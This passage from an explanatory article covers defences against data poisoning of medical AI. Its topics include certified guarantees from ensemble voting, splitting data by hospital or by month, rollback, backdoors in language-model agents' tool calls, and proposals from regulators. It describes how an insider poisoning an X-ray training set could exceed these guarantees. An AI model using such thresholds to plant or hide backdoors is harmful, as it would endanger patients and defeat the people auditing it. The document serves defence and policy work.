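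Suppose 38 models vote "tumour" and 12 vote "healthy". In the worst case, every poisoned record reaches a different model and switches its vote. After 12 switches, the result is still 26 to 24. After 13 it would be a tie. In general, the answer survives any number of added or removed records up to:

(winning votes − runner-up's votes − 1) / 2, rounded down

Here that is (38 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 12.5, which rounds down to 12 records. Subtracting 1 allows for ties that go to the other answer. An altered record counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered image may go into a different part. The result of the same vote therefore holds against only 6 altered records.

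The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs the records. It also doesn't require the company's data to be clean, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. A reviewer who sees a vote of 38 to 12 knows that removing any 12 records would not have changed the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't cause a model trained on clean data to give a wrong answer.

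But the technician added 250 images, and 50 models can guarantee an answer against at most about 25. With 1,000 models, a guarantee against 250 would require at least 751 to agree, and each model would learn from only about 1,000 of the million X-rays.

### What the guarantee costs

Models that learn from less data make more mistakes. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. With 50 models, 70% of the answers were correct, and half the test images were guaranteed to keep a correct answer even if someone added or removed up to nine training images. Accuracy fell to 56% with 250 models and 45% with 1,000. The guarantee also weakened, because poorly trained models rarely agree. On handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, 1,200 models reached 96% accuracy, and the guarantee held for half the test images with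 up to 448 changes to the training data.

For a tumour detector, a large loss of accuracy would probably harm more patients than poisoning does. A much better voting scheme may not exist. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, this method's guarantee is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the individual models need as little training data as possible.

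A manufacturer could get a stronger guarantee from the same votes by splitting the data by hospital instead of by image. The technician would then control one vote out of 50, whether they uploaded 250 images or 25,000, and the result of a 38 to 12 vote would hold even if 12 hospitals were compromised. The manufacturer would need reliable records of which hospital each image came from, and each model would learn from only one hospital's patients and scanners. This approach seems better suited to an insider who can upload many images but works at only one hospital.

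Newer methods need fewer models. The original guarantee assumes that a single poisoned record can always switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the typical correct answer was guaranteed against 219 false labels with 10 models, compared with 173 with 1,000 models. Levine and Feizi had reported 392 false labels with 1,000 models of another kind, so the advance is in needing far fewer models. The guarantee covers only false labels, not the technician's marks, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

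Ghitu and Wicker extended voting to language models. They could guarantee that an AI agent's calls to software tools stayed valid when an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Training takes hardly any more computation, because each model sees only part of the data, but running all the models for every answer is slow.

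Other researchers want guarantees for a single model trained in the normal way. Sosnin and colleagues calculate an approximate region that contains every set of parameters an attacker could produce, then check whether the model's answer is the same throughout it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues object that such regions can become too large to be useful after a few training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) replaces this approximation with an exact calculation, but such calculations can be very slow. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe a related exact method as practical only for a few hundred training records.

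### When new data never stops

A guarantee that covers a fixed number of poisoned records offers less protection in a product that keeps collecting data. If it covers 12 records and the technician adds one poisoned image a month, the guarantee no longer holds in the thirteenth month.

The company could add models as its data grows, but the attacker's total grows too. Suppose each model needs m records to work well. With N records, the company can train N/m models, and the guarantee can cover at most half that number, or N/(2m) poisoned records. An attacker who supplies a share p of the data has added pN. The attacker exceeds the allowance whenever:

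p > 1/(2m)

The formula no longer contains N, so collecting more data doesn't raise the limit. If each model needs 1,000 X-rays, the limit is one poisoned image in 2,000, even if all the models agree.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, suggest limiting how long an attack lasts instead of how many records it adds. For example, a company could train a new model each month on that month's X-rays and have the latest 24 vote. An attack that lasts five months can affect only five votes, even with thousands of poisoned images, so a vote of 18 to 6 would fall to 13 to 11 at worst. If each model learned from two months of data, the same attack could affect six models and force a tie.

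This method requires dates that an attacker can't falsify, such as the date the company first received each image. It suits periodic retraining and short attacks, such as a technician uploading poisoned images for a few months. An attacker who continues for more than a year could still win the vote. Another drawback is that some of the voting models would be two years old.

A device that updates itself with every reading has no separate monthly models to count. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* offers guarantees for this kind of learning, even against an attacker who watches the device and adapts. So far the researchers can calculate these guarantees only for averages and simple linear classifiers. The heart monitor's baseline is a kind of average, so a simplified version of it might qualify. But the researchers assume that only a fixed share of the readings is poisoned, and their guarantees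 limit the average harm over time, not the harm on any particular day.

### Returning to a trusted version

Rollback limits the harm once someone discovers an attack. The company could show a reviewer a signed copy of an earlier version, its test results, the list of data it learned from, and a timed exercise in which staff restored it. This requires storage and regular practice. Rollback works against any attacker whose records entered the data after that version was saved, but not against a backdoor in an older pretrained component.

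The old version may also no longer be safe to use. In the final round of the sepsis experiment, Afdideh and colleagues' system rejected the retrained model and raised an alarm about the released one, which performed badly on the corrupted batch, so there was no safe model to use. A rollback plan should therefore include what a hospital does without the software.

Splitting the training data can reduce the retraining needed for a repair. Sosnin and colleagues describe a method that trains a separate model on each part of the data and retrains only the models whose parts contain records someone wants to remove. If a rule based on pixel values had spread the technician's 250 images over 50 parts, nearly every part would contain some, and the company would have to retrain almost every model. If the company had split the data by hospital, it could retrain or drop only one model.

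### What reformers want

American and allied security agencies already recommend that companies sign their training data. A binding rule could require every high-risk product to have a record of who supplied and labelled its data. Abtahi and colleagues criticise current rules for not requiring security audits of AI vendors or checks on their supply chains. They list tracking a model's origin as the main defence against a poisoned pretrained model.

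They also want regulators to require poisoning tests before sale and during use. They say, fairly, that the EU's AI Act lacks specific requirements for such tests, although the draft European standard has a clause on them. A useful test would have the manufacturer plant 50, 100, 250 and 500 marked images in copies of its training set, then report how many its checks removed and how often the backdoor still worked. As with any red-team exercise, a good result wouldn't show that the released model is clean.

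Afdideh and colleagues propose limits on how far a model's performance may fall below a fixed reference. In their sepsis experiment, the original model's sensitivity was 0.723, and later versions were allowed to score at most 0.015 lower. One later version scored 0.702, so the system sent it for clinical review even though it was above the minimum of 0.66. These thresholds are illustrative. The limit would also miss a backdoor, as would any fixed baseline.

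Finally, Abtahi and colleagues propose a system for reporting suspected manipulation of medical AI. Existing reporting duties mostly depend on harm to patients. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on AI devices in FDA's adverse event database, which judged FDA's reporting system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. If manufacturers had to share suspicions, one that found strange labels in a hospital's data could warn others that use data from the same hospital.

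One early opportunity is the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data across the EU. The Commission must adopt detailed rules for it by March 2027, and Abtahi and colleagues want the rules to require robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification of vendors. Support for the medical proposals may be narrower than it looks, because Abtahi and Seoane co-wrote both papers.

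### Objections to the proposals

Cost is the most obvious objection. Keeping origin records mostly takes organisation, but poisoning tests require training the model several more times, and voting requires running dozens of models for every patient. A large manufacturer could afford this. A small company or a hospital that builds its own software might have no specialist in this kind of attack, and strict rules could push it out of the market. Regulators could reduce the burden by requiring less for a locked model trained once on vetted data than for one that learns from every customer.

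The privacy objection is that the proposals require companies to keep and compare more patient data. Abtahi and colleagues say most hospitals avoid searching for anomalies across identifiable records for fear of breaking privacy law. The researchers regard this as an operational hurdle rather than an absolute legal barrier. Rollback creates another conflict, because a company that keeps old datasets for investigations may also have to delete a patient's records on request. Origin records could at least use coded identities that only the hospital can decode.

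A duty to report suspicions could also produce many weak reports, since honest labelling errors are far more common than attacks. It could damage a hospital's reputation before anyone had investigated. Keeping reports confidential and requiring them only above a threshold, such as a cluster of wrong labels from one source, would reduce both problems.

False assurance is harder to fix. A company could advertise its software as "certified against poisoning" when the certificate covers only nine added images, and only for half the test cases. Or it could pass a poisoning test that used one obvious mark, then spend less on checking its labels. Regulators could require companies to state with each claim how many poisoned records it covers, what kind of attack and what share of patients. A buyer could then see that a guarantee against nine images offers little protection from a technician who can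 upload 250.
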